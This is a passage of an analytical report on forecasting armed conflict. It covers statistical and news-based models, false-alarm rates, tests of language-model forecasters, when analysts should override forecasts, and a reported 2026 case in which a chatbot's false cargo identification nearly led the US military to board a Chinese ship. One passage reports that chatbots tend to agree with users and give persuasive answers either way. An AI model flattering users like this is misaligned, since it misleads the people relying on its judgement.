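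Almost 90 percent of the 2,112 onsets came within two years of the previous violence. A model can therefore get most cases right just by counting the months since the last death. But many of these onsets are hardly new conflicts. If people die in January and March but not in February, March counts as an onset, though most officials would call it a lull in the same war. Only a little over 200 onsets came more than two years after the previous violence, so a model has few examples of how a long peace ends.

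### Why income and type of government add little

Past violence also dominates because the data on it are unusually detailed. UCDP records deaths by month and place, while figures on income or government usually come once a year for a whole country and change slowly. Those national figures can help explain why Kessara is at greater risk than Norway, but not why it is at greater risk in September than in March.

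Von der Maase built a neural network that forecasts conflict using only past violence. It treats monthly maps of deaths like the frames of a film and predicts the next ones. For each grid cell in Africa and the Middle East, it forecasts the probability of violence and the number of deaths up to 36 months ahead. On data from 2016–2018, it beat an earlier VIEWS model that also used information on protests, geography, politics and the economy. Slow-moving indicators therefore seem to add little to forecasts of how intense violence will be, at least at this level of detail.

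This approach is weak in peaceful places because, if a cell and its neighbours have no history of violence, the network has almost no information on which to base a forecast.

### What newspapers add after ten quiet years

Mueller and Rauh tried to fill that gap with news. They collected more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services and used an algorithm to sort the text into 30 topics. They trained random forests on data from 1989 onwards, retraining them each month, and forecast onsets one month ahead from February 2005 to August 2020. The table shows how well three versions of the model ranked countries by risk.

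| Information used | AUC, all cases | AUC, no deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Predictions based on past violence were excellent overall but no better than guessing in countries that had been peaceful for ten years. News articles provided all of the model's skill in those countries, but their value could not be seen in the overall score, which was the same without them.

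The model used declines in newspaper coverage of some topics as well as increases in others. Before conflict broke out in a long-peaceful country, newspapers wrote almost twice as much as usual about terrorism and less about trade, transport and the economy. Mueller and Rauh found that adding a standard set of predictors, including political institutions, child mortality and wars in neighbouring countries, didn't consistently improve the forecasts.

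In this study, one death in a terrorist attack counts as an onset, so an onset can be much smaller than a war. The authors report similar results for outbreaks that killed at least 50 people. Forecasting a year ahead was harder in the countries that had long been at peace, with an AUC of 0.73.

The model missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. In Lesotho, its estimate rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no onset, so this counts as a false alarm. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimate was high for a long time before anyone died. Those early months also count as false alarms, though the warnings might have been useful to a government planning prevention.

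### Why most alarms are false

Even a model that ranks long-peaceful countries well will raise far more false alarms than true ones. At 0.2 percent a month, conflict starts in 20 of every 10,000 months in such countries. A model that catches 70 percent of these onsets and wrongly flags 25 percent of the other months would raise 14 true alarms and 2,495 false ones. The 70 and 25 percent rates are illustrative and do not come from the study, but a model with an AUC near 0.79 could plausibly have them.

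| | Conflict starts | Peace continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 2,495 | 2,509 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 7,485 | 7,491 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is 14 out of 2,509, or about 0.6 percent. The model has some predictive value, because conflict is seven times as likely in a flagged month as in an unflagged one, but conflict is so rare that the risk in a flagged month is still small. To reach a precision of 20 percent while catching the same 14 onsets, the model could raise no more than 56 false alarms, which means flagging about 0.6 percent of the peaceful months instead of 25 percent.

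A longer forecast horizon improves precision. If the risk stays at 0.2 percent each month, the chance of an onset within a year is 1 − 0.998¹², or about 2.4 percent. With the same two rates, precision rises to about 6 percent. The ministry gets fewer false alarms but learns less about when to act.

Counting false alarms by month also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A model that flags Lesotho for twelve months in a row produces twelve false alarms, but officials would probably treat them as a single warning.

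### The live system since 2021

Mueller and Rauh's work became Conflictforecast.org, one of the four systems introduced earlier. Mueller and colleagues have reported results up to August 2023, most of them from rerunning the model on earlier years. The model's AUC of about 0.85 for new armed conflicts in peaceful countries isn't directly comparable with the 0.79 in the original study, because the later test used countries that had been peaceful for five years instead of ten, a horizon of a year instead of a month, and a higher threshold for conflict.

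Average precision shows the gap between old and new conflicts more clearly, at 0.71 across all onsets and 0.15 after five years of peace. The model didn't get worse over time, although the test years included the Arab Spring and the pandemic, which changed what newspapers wrote about. The team also found no obvious failures caused by press censorship, which is some reassurance about the risk of deception described earlier.

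The website also publishes a version of the model that uses only news. It is less accurate on average, but it sometimes did better than the main model when flagging only the few long-peaceful countries with the highest predicted risk. The team suggests that users who worry about surprises look at both.

This sensitivity came with many more errors in a related test, in which the models forecast whether violence would move to a higher or lower level over the next three months. The news-only version caught 82 percent of escalations, against 71 percent for the main model. But it was right in only 52 percent of the cases where the level stayed the same, against 87 percent for the main model. There were 1,345 escalations and 21,344 cases of no change, so the news-only version caught about 150 more escalations and made about 7,500 more mistakes when nothing changed.

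By 2023, the team could check only three months of grid-cell forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The AUC was 0.97. When the model flagged enough cells to catch half of those that saw violence, about three-quarters of the flagged cells were correct. These figures don't separate long-peaceful cells from those near recent fighting.

### The VIEWS prediction challenge

The VIEWS challenge is a larger test of forecasts made before the events they predict. An earlier VIEWS competition had shown the need for one. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that making useful conflict predictions remained "daunting" despite a decade of progress. According to Hegre and colleagues, even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

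For the new challenge, 13 teams, including Mueller and Rauh's, submitted forecasts in late June 2024, using data that ended in April. They forecast deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Some teams covered countries worldwide, some grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, and some both. The methods included random forests, neural networks and searches for past sequences of violence that resembled recent ones. The teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available before that year began.

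The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks. The table gives the country-level CRPS for four of these in 2018–2023. Lower scores are better.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nobody dies anywhere | 56.84 |
| Last month | The latest monthly toll continues, with some random variation | 158.16 |
| Conflictology | Each of the country's last 12 monthly tolls is equally likely | 49.36 |
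| World history | The toll resembles a random month in any country over the past 20 years | 56.17 |

The "last month" benchmark did so badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 and the zero forecast scored 54. It had applied the very high tolls of the latest available month to every month of the next year. Conflictology avoids this by using twelve months instead of one.

The Conflictology benchmark would be useless for Kessara. The country has been at peace for nine years, so its last 12 monthly death tolls are all zero, and the benchmark would put the chance of any conflict deaths at zero. Yet PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the challenge in February 2025, for both countries and grid cells. Two teams' models were close behind at country level.

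A forecast that rules out war in every peaceful country can lead the rankings because most deaths occur in wars that have already started. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports that 57,166 people died in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, 14,537 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 10,506 in Sudan. All four were already at war when the teams made their forecasts. If fighting in Kessara killed 30 people in one month of the challenge, a forecast of zero would have an error of 30, which would add only about 0.01 to the score when averaged over 190 countries and 12 months.

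The February standings were interim. In a March 2026 version of *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report that their models ranked first among the contributions for grid cells over the full period. It is unclear whether they also overtook Conflictology, because the organisers' benchmarks may not count as contributions.

Their models first estimate the chance that anyone will die in a cell and then how many people might die. In the 2018–2023 tests, they beat the benchmarks with few exceptions. The main model's average error was 12 percent below that of the zero forecast in 2019 and 1 percent below in 2022. In a simulation, the team found that small differences like these can reflect large improvements in places with violence, because nearly every cell is peaceful.

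The models were better at predicting where people would die than when. They tended to predict a higher risk in all the cells around an active conflict without identifying in which of them people would die. They also missed serious violence in a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where they had estimated the chance of any deaths at less than 1 percent.

When Mittermaier and colleagues looked only at countries and years with violence, their models clearly beat the benchmarks. But nobody can make that selection in advance, and it favours any forecast that predicts more deaths, because it removes most of the false alarms.

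### Language models and conflict data

Language models might predict war in peaceful countries better than Mueller and Rauh's model does, because they can read the news itself, while that model only counts topics. The published tests on conflict data are discouraging, but they use old models and mostly cover countries already at war.

One of the earliest studies of conflict forecasting with language models, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on five countries in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East. The models had to predict whether violence would rise, fall or stay the same, and how many people would die. They were poor at predicting the trend. Giving GPT-4 recent news and data on deaths cut its average error for Israel from 218 deaths a month to 94, but raised it for Somalia from 326 to 363.

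A later study used 22 countries and slightly newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), Nemkova gave them only a country's name and a date, and asked whether deaths over 30 days would rise more than 30 percent above the recent level. The study scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

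A score of 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as answering "yes" every time, and Llama scored 0.374. A simple regression scored 0.402 using 11 facts about recent violence, without any information identifying the country.

The language models often seemed to base their predictions on the country itself rather than on its situation that month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language coverage for the amount of violence they suffer, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023.

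The comparison with the regression was uneven because the regression had recent figures on deaths and the language models did not. Nemkova then gave the two language models the number of violent events in each of the previous three months, but both did worse, with GPT-4o's score falling to 0.168. Even with these counts, the language models had less relevant information than the regression, because the question was about deaths.

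*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) gave the same two models much more evidence, in a test on five countries at war. The models received 60 days of data on the conflict, economic indicators and the forecasts of statistical models, and predicted whether deaths would rise sharply in the next two weeks. Llama's first answers scored 0.278, and asking it to reflect on them barely helped. The score rose to 0.379 when Llama had to name the kind of uncertainty it faced and then take a matching step, such as comparing sources that disagreed. Deaths rose sharply in 21 percent of cases, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.35, only slightly below Llama's best result.

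None of these studies tested a current model, or the kind of system that had matched the best human forecasters by 2026. They show that a language model can contain a lot of information about a country's history and still be bad at predicting whether the next month will be different. Current systems may have overcome this weakness, but a good score on general questions doesn't prove it. Even a good score on countries at war wouldn't show that a system could foresee the end of Kessara's nine years of peace.

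### Wars between states

Most conflict models learn mainly from civil wars, and Mueller and colleagues don't attempt to forecast invasions. VIEWS includes deaths in wars between states, but such wars have been rare since 1990, when its data begin.

The way modellers arrange the data makes the problem worse. A table with one row for each country and month describes Kessara but not its relations with its neighbours. If a neighbouring army moved to the border, Kessara's income, government and record of violence would stay the same. News coverage might change, but only if reporters knew about the troops. One team in the VIEWS challenge used data on pairs of opponents. Such data helps with opponents who have fought before, but two states that have never fought have no record of fighting for a model to learn from.

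A model can also correctly predict violence but fail to predict an invasion. Fighting in eastern Ukraine had continued since 2014, so a forecast of some deaths there in 2022 would have been correct but of little use to anyone preparing for Russia's full-scale attack. A useful forecast would have had to give a realistic chance of tens of thousands of deaths, which a model could hardly have derived from the record of fighting in the east.

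The VIEWS challenge period included two attacks by one state on another: India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 and the American bombing of Iran in June. An average over every country and month gives almost no information about how the models did on these cases. The organisers could publish the forecasts for those countries separately, but two cases would still be too few to judge a method.

### Whether a weak signal is better than none

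Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme finds public models useful only once violence is under way. The evidence supports him to the extent that models work best in ongoing conflicts. When the war in Sudan worsened in late 2025, VIEWS more than doubled its forecast of deaths there for 2026 within a month, according to PRIO. No model has been shown to respond as clearly to trouble in a country with no recent conflict deaths.

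An unreliable forecast can still be better than none. Suppose 100 countries have had no armed conflict for five years, and each has a 3 percent chance of one in any given year. Over the next five years, that makes about 15 new conflicts. A model with 20 percent precision and 20 percent recall, like the one behind Conflictforecast.org, would raise about 15 flags. Three would be right and 12 false, and the model would miss 12 of the 15 conflicts. Fifteen flags raised at random, each for one country in one year, would probably catch one conflict or none.

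Whether three correct flags are worth twelve false ones depends on the costs of acting and of war, which Mueller and Rauh also model. Twelve false alarms in five years would be easily tolerable if each flag only prompted an analyst to spend two days reading about a country, but unacceptable if each led to a peacekeeping deployment.

Analysts use the news to decide which countries to watch, but news coverage is far thinner for some wars than for others. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles for every violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 for every one in Israel. An analyst who relies on the English-language press may pay too little attention to the places that most need it. A model that learns from news has a similar problem, but one that uses records of violence can at least draw attention to a country that is no longer in the headlines. Those records are of little help in a country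 without recent violence.

### Whether analysts do better on the same cases

Nobody seems to have measured whether analysts are better than models at foreseeing conflict in countries that have long been at peace. The VIEWS challenge had no human entrants, and Mueller and Rauh compared their model only with other models. The forecasting tournaments described earlier mixed questions about war with many others, and the Canadian study of analysts' accuracy had no other forecasts to compare with theirs.

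People might well do better than models. Mueller and Rauh write that news topics give their model "something like a contextual awareness" that is obvious to human observers. Someone who knows Kessara could understand at once why a quarrel between the president and the governor matters, while the model has to infer the danger from a change in the mix of news. But the analyst would also have to remember how rarely such quarrels lead to war, because someone who saw danger in every quarrel would have flagged Belarus in 2020 along with a great many countries where nothing happened.

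At 0.2 percent a month, 100 long-peaceful countries would have between two and three onsets a year, so a live test would take more than 12 years to collect 30. Analysts cannot be tested on the past instead, because they already know which countries went to war.

A quicker way is to use old watchlists. A foreign ministry that has kept its lists of worrying countries could mark the countries on each list that were at peace at the time. It could then have a model pick the same number of peaceful countries, using only data available on the date of the list, and count the conflicts that later broke out in each group. The comparison would be fair only if officials had chosen countries purely for their risk of war, which rules out the EU's list of priorities.

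## Whether analysts improve a forecast by overriding it

An override is an analyst's decision to change, replace or disregard a model's output. An analyst who raises a model's estimate for Kessara from 6 to 20 percent has overridden it, and so has one who leaves the number out of the report. Ministries allow this because analysts sometimes have information that a model lacks. But overrides don't necessarily make forecasts more accurate on average, and most of the evidence is about people who aren't intelligence analysts.

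### How readers understand a probability

An analyst can't sensibly correct a number without understanding it, and small probabilities are easy to dismiss. If a model gives a country a 5 percent chance of conflict this year, most readers will expect peace, and they will usually be right. But if it gives 20 countries 5 percent each, and the risks are unrelated, the chance of conflict in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A reader who expects peace in all 20 will probably be wrong about at least one.

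A reader also needs the base rate, because a 5 percent forecast is high for a country that has had ten years of peace and very low for one that had fighting last month.

Readers can also misunderstand what a 30 percent risk refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of pedestrians in five cities about the meaning of that phrase. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days with similar conditions. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30 percent of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30 percent of the area. Someone could similarly take a 30 percent risk of conflict in Kessara's northern province to mean fighting in 30 percent of its districts. A forecaster can prevent this by writing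 that about three in ten provinces with this score see at least 25 deaths within a year.

Probabilities expressed in words are even easier to misunderstand than numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that the man who wrote the phrase meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement.

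Official definitions of probability terms are of limited help because readers don't look them up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested the American intelligence agencies' approved terms, such as "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 percent, on 924 people online. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time. Printing the range in brackets beside the term raised this to 66 percent. Letting readers click through to a table of definitions or hover over the term to see the range made little difference.

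Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested some officials' worry that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage recklessness in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. National security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who estimated badly. An analyst who overrides a forecast is estimating probabilities too, so this result is a reason to score analysts and give them feedback.

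### Explanations that make a forecast more persuasive

Many systems now show which inputs raised a forecast. A chart for Kessara might attribute two of the forecast's six percentage points to recent news coverage and one to infant mortality. An analyst deciding whether to override the forecast needs to know what the model has taken into account, and the chart helps with this. But it only shows how the inputs moved the estimate, and would look just as clear if the estimate were badly wrong. If two predictors usually rise and fall together, as poverty and infant mortality do, the way the chart divides the effect between them may also be nearly arbitrary.

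In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were favourable and answer questions from an American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and system together more accurate. The participants weren't forecasters, but an analyst working to a deadline on an unfamiliar country may respond to explanations in much the same way.

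### When an override is justified

Paul Meehl, who collected the early comparisons of clinicians with formulas, accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The injury strongly affects whether the professor will go, but the formula doesn't include it because broken legs are too rare in its data. To improve a forecast by overriding it, an analyst likewise needs to know something that affects the outcome and that the model hasn't already used.

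Suppose that in mid-July a model gives Kessara a 3 percent chance of conflict over the next three months. An informant then reports that the governor is mobilising his militia. The analyst thinks that militias mobilise before 40 percent of wars but in only 5 percent of comparable periods that stay peaceful. If the informant is certainly right, the news is eight times likelier if war is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by this factor:

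new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if war is coming / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The old odds are 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 8 gives 0.247. Converting back to a probability gives 0.247 / 1.247, or about 20 percent, so the analyst has good reason to override the model.

But Kessara's newspapers may have covered the mobilisation in June, and the model may use newspaper coverage. The 3 percent would then already include part of the factor of eight. If the coverage multiplied the odds by four, the model would have given about 0.8 percent without it, and the informant adds only a factor of two, which raises the risk to about 6 percent. An analyst who still multiplied the odds by eight would count the same mobilisation twice and report a risk more than three times too high.

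Doubt about the source can reduce the answer just as much. Suppose the newspapers have printed nothing, but the informant reports a mobilisation 90 percent of the time when there is one and 20 percent of the time when there isn't. The chance of getting this report is then

- if war is coming: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48 percent
- if it isn't: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23.5 percent

The report is only about twice as likely before a war as at other times, so the estimate again rises to only 6 percent. Almost all the false reports come from the many periods when nothing is happening.

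The factor is a judgement, and analysts can easily make it too large because they remember mobilisations that led to wars better than those that did not. If militias in countries like Kessara mobilise before most elections, for show or to guard polling stations, the news is much weaker evidence of war. Evidence can also lower the forecast. If the governor accepted a seat in the cabinet, and such deals were four times as common before peaceful periods as before wars, the 3 percent would fall to about 0.8 percent.

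An analyst can usually find out what information a statistical model has used by checking its list of predictors and the date of its newest data. This is harder with a language model that searches the web, because its sources change with every question. The analyst would need a log of the pages it retrieved. Alternatively, if security rules allow, the analyst could run the model again with the informant's report included and see how much the estimate changes.

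Facts that justify overriding a model are rare, and people tend to see too many of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) conclude in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Analysts who know a country well will always know something that isn't in the model, but most of it, such as a governor's hobbies, has no bearing on whether he will fight.

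### Rejecting a model after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in a series of experiments. In most of them, participants used application data to forecast how well business school students had done, and in the others they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, made their own forecasts, did both or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

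People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. Rejecting the model reduced accuracy, because people made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model when forecasting students' success and 90 to 97 percent more when ranking states. Participants forgave human errors more readily than the model's.

Analysts see conflict models make many errors. About four in five of the flags that Mueller and colleagues' model raises after five years of peace are false, so an analyst who follows quiet countries will see mostly false alarms from it. This can lead to aversion even if the analyst's own watchlist would do worse, because few analysts count their own false alarms. But rejecting a model isn't always aversion, since an analyst is right to ignore a model that has never forecast an invasion when the question is about an invasion.

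People are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers asked people to forecast high school students' scores on a mathematics test. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a second experiment, people who could move forecasts by at most two points were almost as willing to use the model as those who could move them by ten.

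People who could make small changes to the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who had to either accept the forecasts unchanged or not use them. Their changes often made the forecasts slightly worse, but they gained more by using the model instead of relying on their own judgement alone. A ministry could copy this by letting analysts move a forecast by a few points without approval. A strict limit would rule out the change from 3 to 20 percent, so the ministry would also need a way for analysts to exceed it when they find a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account.

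*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in most of its experiments that ordinary people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. One experiment included people who worked in national security for the US government. They relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The sample of professionals was small and the algorithm's advice was good, so the result doesn't show that they would also be wrong to distrust a poor model. But it suggests that forecasting experience alone won't teach people when to accept an algorithm's forecast.

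### Which adjustments help in business

Companies have much better records of overrides than intelligence agencies do. A computer forecasts next month's sales of each product, a planner changes the forecast, and a month later the company knows the actual sales. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average.

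Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner usually needs a definite reason to halve a forecast, such as the loss of a big customer, which is a kind of broken-leg case. Small changes are more often tinkering, or a response to chance movements in last month's figures. Planners also did much better when they lowered forecasts than when they raised them. Their upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that they were too optimistic about sales.

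For intelligence, the finding about the size of adjustments is probably more useful than the one about their direction. An analyst who raises a forecast from 6 to 8 percent is unlikely to be responding to anything the model missed, and the change takes time to discuss. Analysts forecasting conflict may be biased towards pessimism, because they expect more blame for missing a war than for raising a false alarm. Checking this would require records of their adjustments.

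The planners could also learn from the results of their changes, which they saw every month on thousands of products. An analyst who raises the forecast risk of war in a peaceful country might wait decades for enough outbreaks to learn from, so the planners' average success is weak evidence of how well analysts would do.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The most direct test of people and machines forecasting geopolitics together was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that produced superforecasters. IARPA paid research teams to build systems that combined human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions.

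SAGE showed some users forecasts from statistical models, while others saw only the historical data. Users could accept, change or ignore a machine forecast. An algorithm then combined the human and machine forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and it corrected for overconfidence.

The system that combined people with machine forecasts was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the data. Adding machine forecasts also let the system cover more questions with fewer people.

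This is good evidence that machine forecasts help people, but weaker evidence that people should override machines. The main comparison was between people who used machine forecasts and people who worked alone, so it can't show whether the first group improved on a machine that was already doing well. The machines were also much weaker than today's. They mostly extended data series such as exchange rates and death counts, so they were of little use for forecasting one-off events.

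*Quantifying Machine Influence over Human Forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) found that users of this system rarely trusted its machine forecasts and tended to prefer models that agreed with what they already thought. Only the best forecasters relied on models in the cases where the models were likely to do well. Weaker forecasters, who needed the help more, were worse at judging when to use it.

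Results from other fields suggest that the value of an override depends on whether the analyst or the model is the better forecaster. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to bring gains when people were better than the AI at the task, and losses when the AI was better. Most of these experiments involved tasks such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. But if the pattern holds for conflict, overrides should become less useful as models overtake analysts, except where the analyst has information the model lacks.

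### Accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's bad advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

In air defence, people have died both because crews relied too much on automated systems, which is known as automation bias, and because crews overrode them. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made these accidents more likely. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.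 According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice affects people's judgements in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

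People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds when they got advice. They were more likely to do so in harder rounds and after doing badly in practice, which is sensible. Their response to the AI also depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 percent of its recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background in it and 16 percent for those with the most.

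Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and more knowledge corrects this. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The most knowledgeable people may have been better at judging the advice, or more attached to their first answers.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively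 tested as when it was still in training. This made little difference to how often the comparison group changed their answers.

Military training might explain the cadets' caution, but so might other differences between them and the public. The cadets took the test three years later, when people knew much more about AI, and future officers may try harder than the average survey respondent to identify enemy aircraft.

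The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the total is about the same as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed.

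None of these participants was a working intelligence analyst, and none was forecasting. A person can check an aircraft's identification against a picture within seconds, but has no similar way to check a forecast of a 6 percent risk of war. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who got no recommendation had no chance to change their answers. These errors may be the more dangerous kind in conflict prevention, because models miss most new conflicts in peaceful countries, and an analyst who is reassured when the model gives no warning will miss them too.

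### Forecasting with help from a language model

Language models let forecasters get machine advice through something more like a conversation. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant that they could consult as often as they liked. The researchers prompted one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

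Both assistants made people's forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group's, even though one was designed to give bad advice. One unusual question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the gains were 41 percent for the good assistant and 29 percent for the bad one. People may have ignored the worst advice, or benefited from having facts and an initial estimate to question. The study didn't find consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more, or that the assistants made everyone's forecasts alike.

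The participants were not analysts, and the assistants used a model from 2023. Many people who consult a current system will be less accurate than it is, so it is now more useful to compare the AI's original forecast with the forecast after a person has revised it. A study of whether people improve when they get help doesn't make that comparison.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. This made the models 17 to 28 percent more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. The models were in the same position as analysts who see a machine's forecast. These models are now old, and people may weigh advice differently, but the result is a reason for a ministry to try averaging before it relies on analysts to judge when to revise their forecasts.

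Other recent research on how people use language models is less encouraging. Defense One (2026) reported that in January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on answers even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence. Neither study was about forecasting, but this tendency could be a particular problem for overrides. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether the governor's mobilisation justifies raising the estimate may get a persuasive yes, and would have got an equally persuasive no by asking the opposite question.

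### A Chinese ship and a false identification

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. The report was false, and the error came from a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

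An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command, where it looked like any other.

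Armed teams were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a source who told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

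The account rests on four unnamed sources, and the remark about starting a war is one person's opinion. It is still a clear example of misplaced trust in a machine. However, the chatbot made an identification, which was either true or false, rather than a forecast, so the incident is not evidence about whether analysts should trust forecasts. Human review failed when the analyst who was supposed to check the chatbot passed on its mistake, but it worked when officials went back to the evidence and caught the error.

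Base rates would have been a reason for suspicion even if the chatbot had been very reliable. Suppose that one in 100 ships that attract an analyst's attention carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot correctly classifies 99 percent of the ships that carry them and 99 percent of those that don't. Only half of the ships it flags would be carrying nuclear components, for the same reason that most alarms about war in peaceful countries are false.

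The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and choosing targets. A label stating that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest would have taken almost no effort to add and might have made officials check sooner.

### Records that would show whether overrides help

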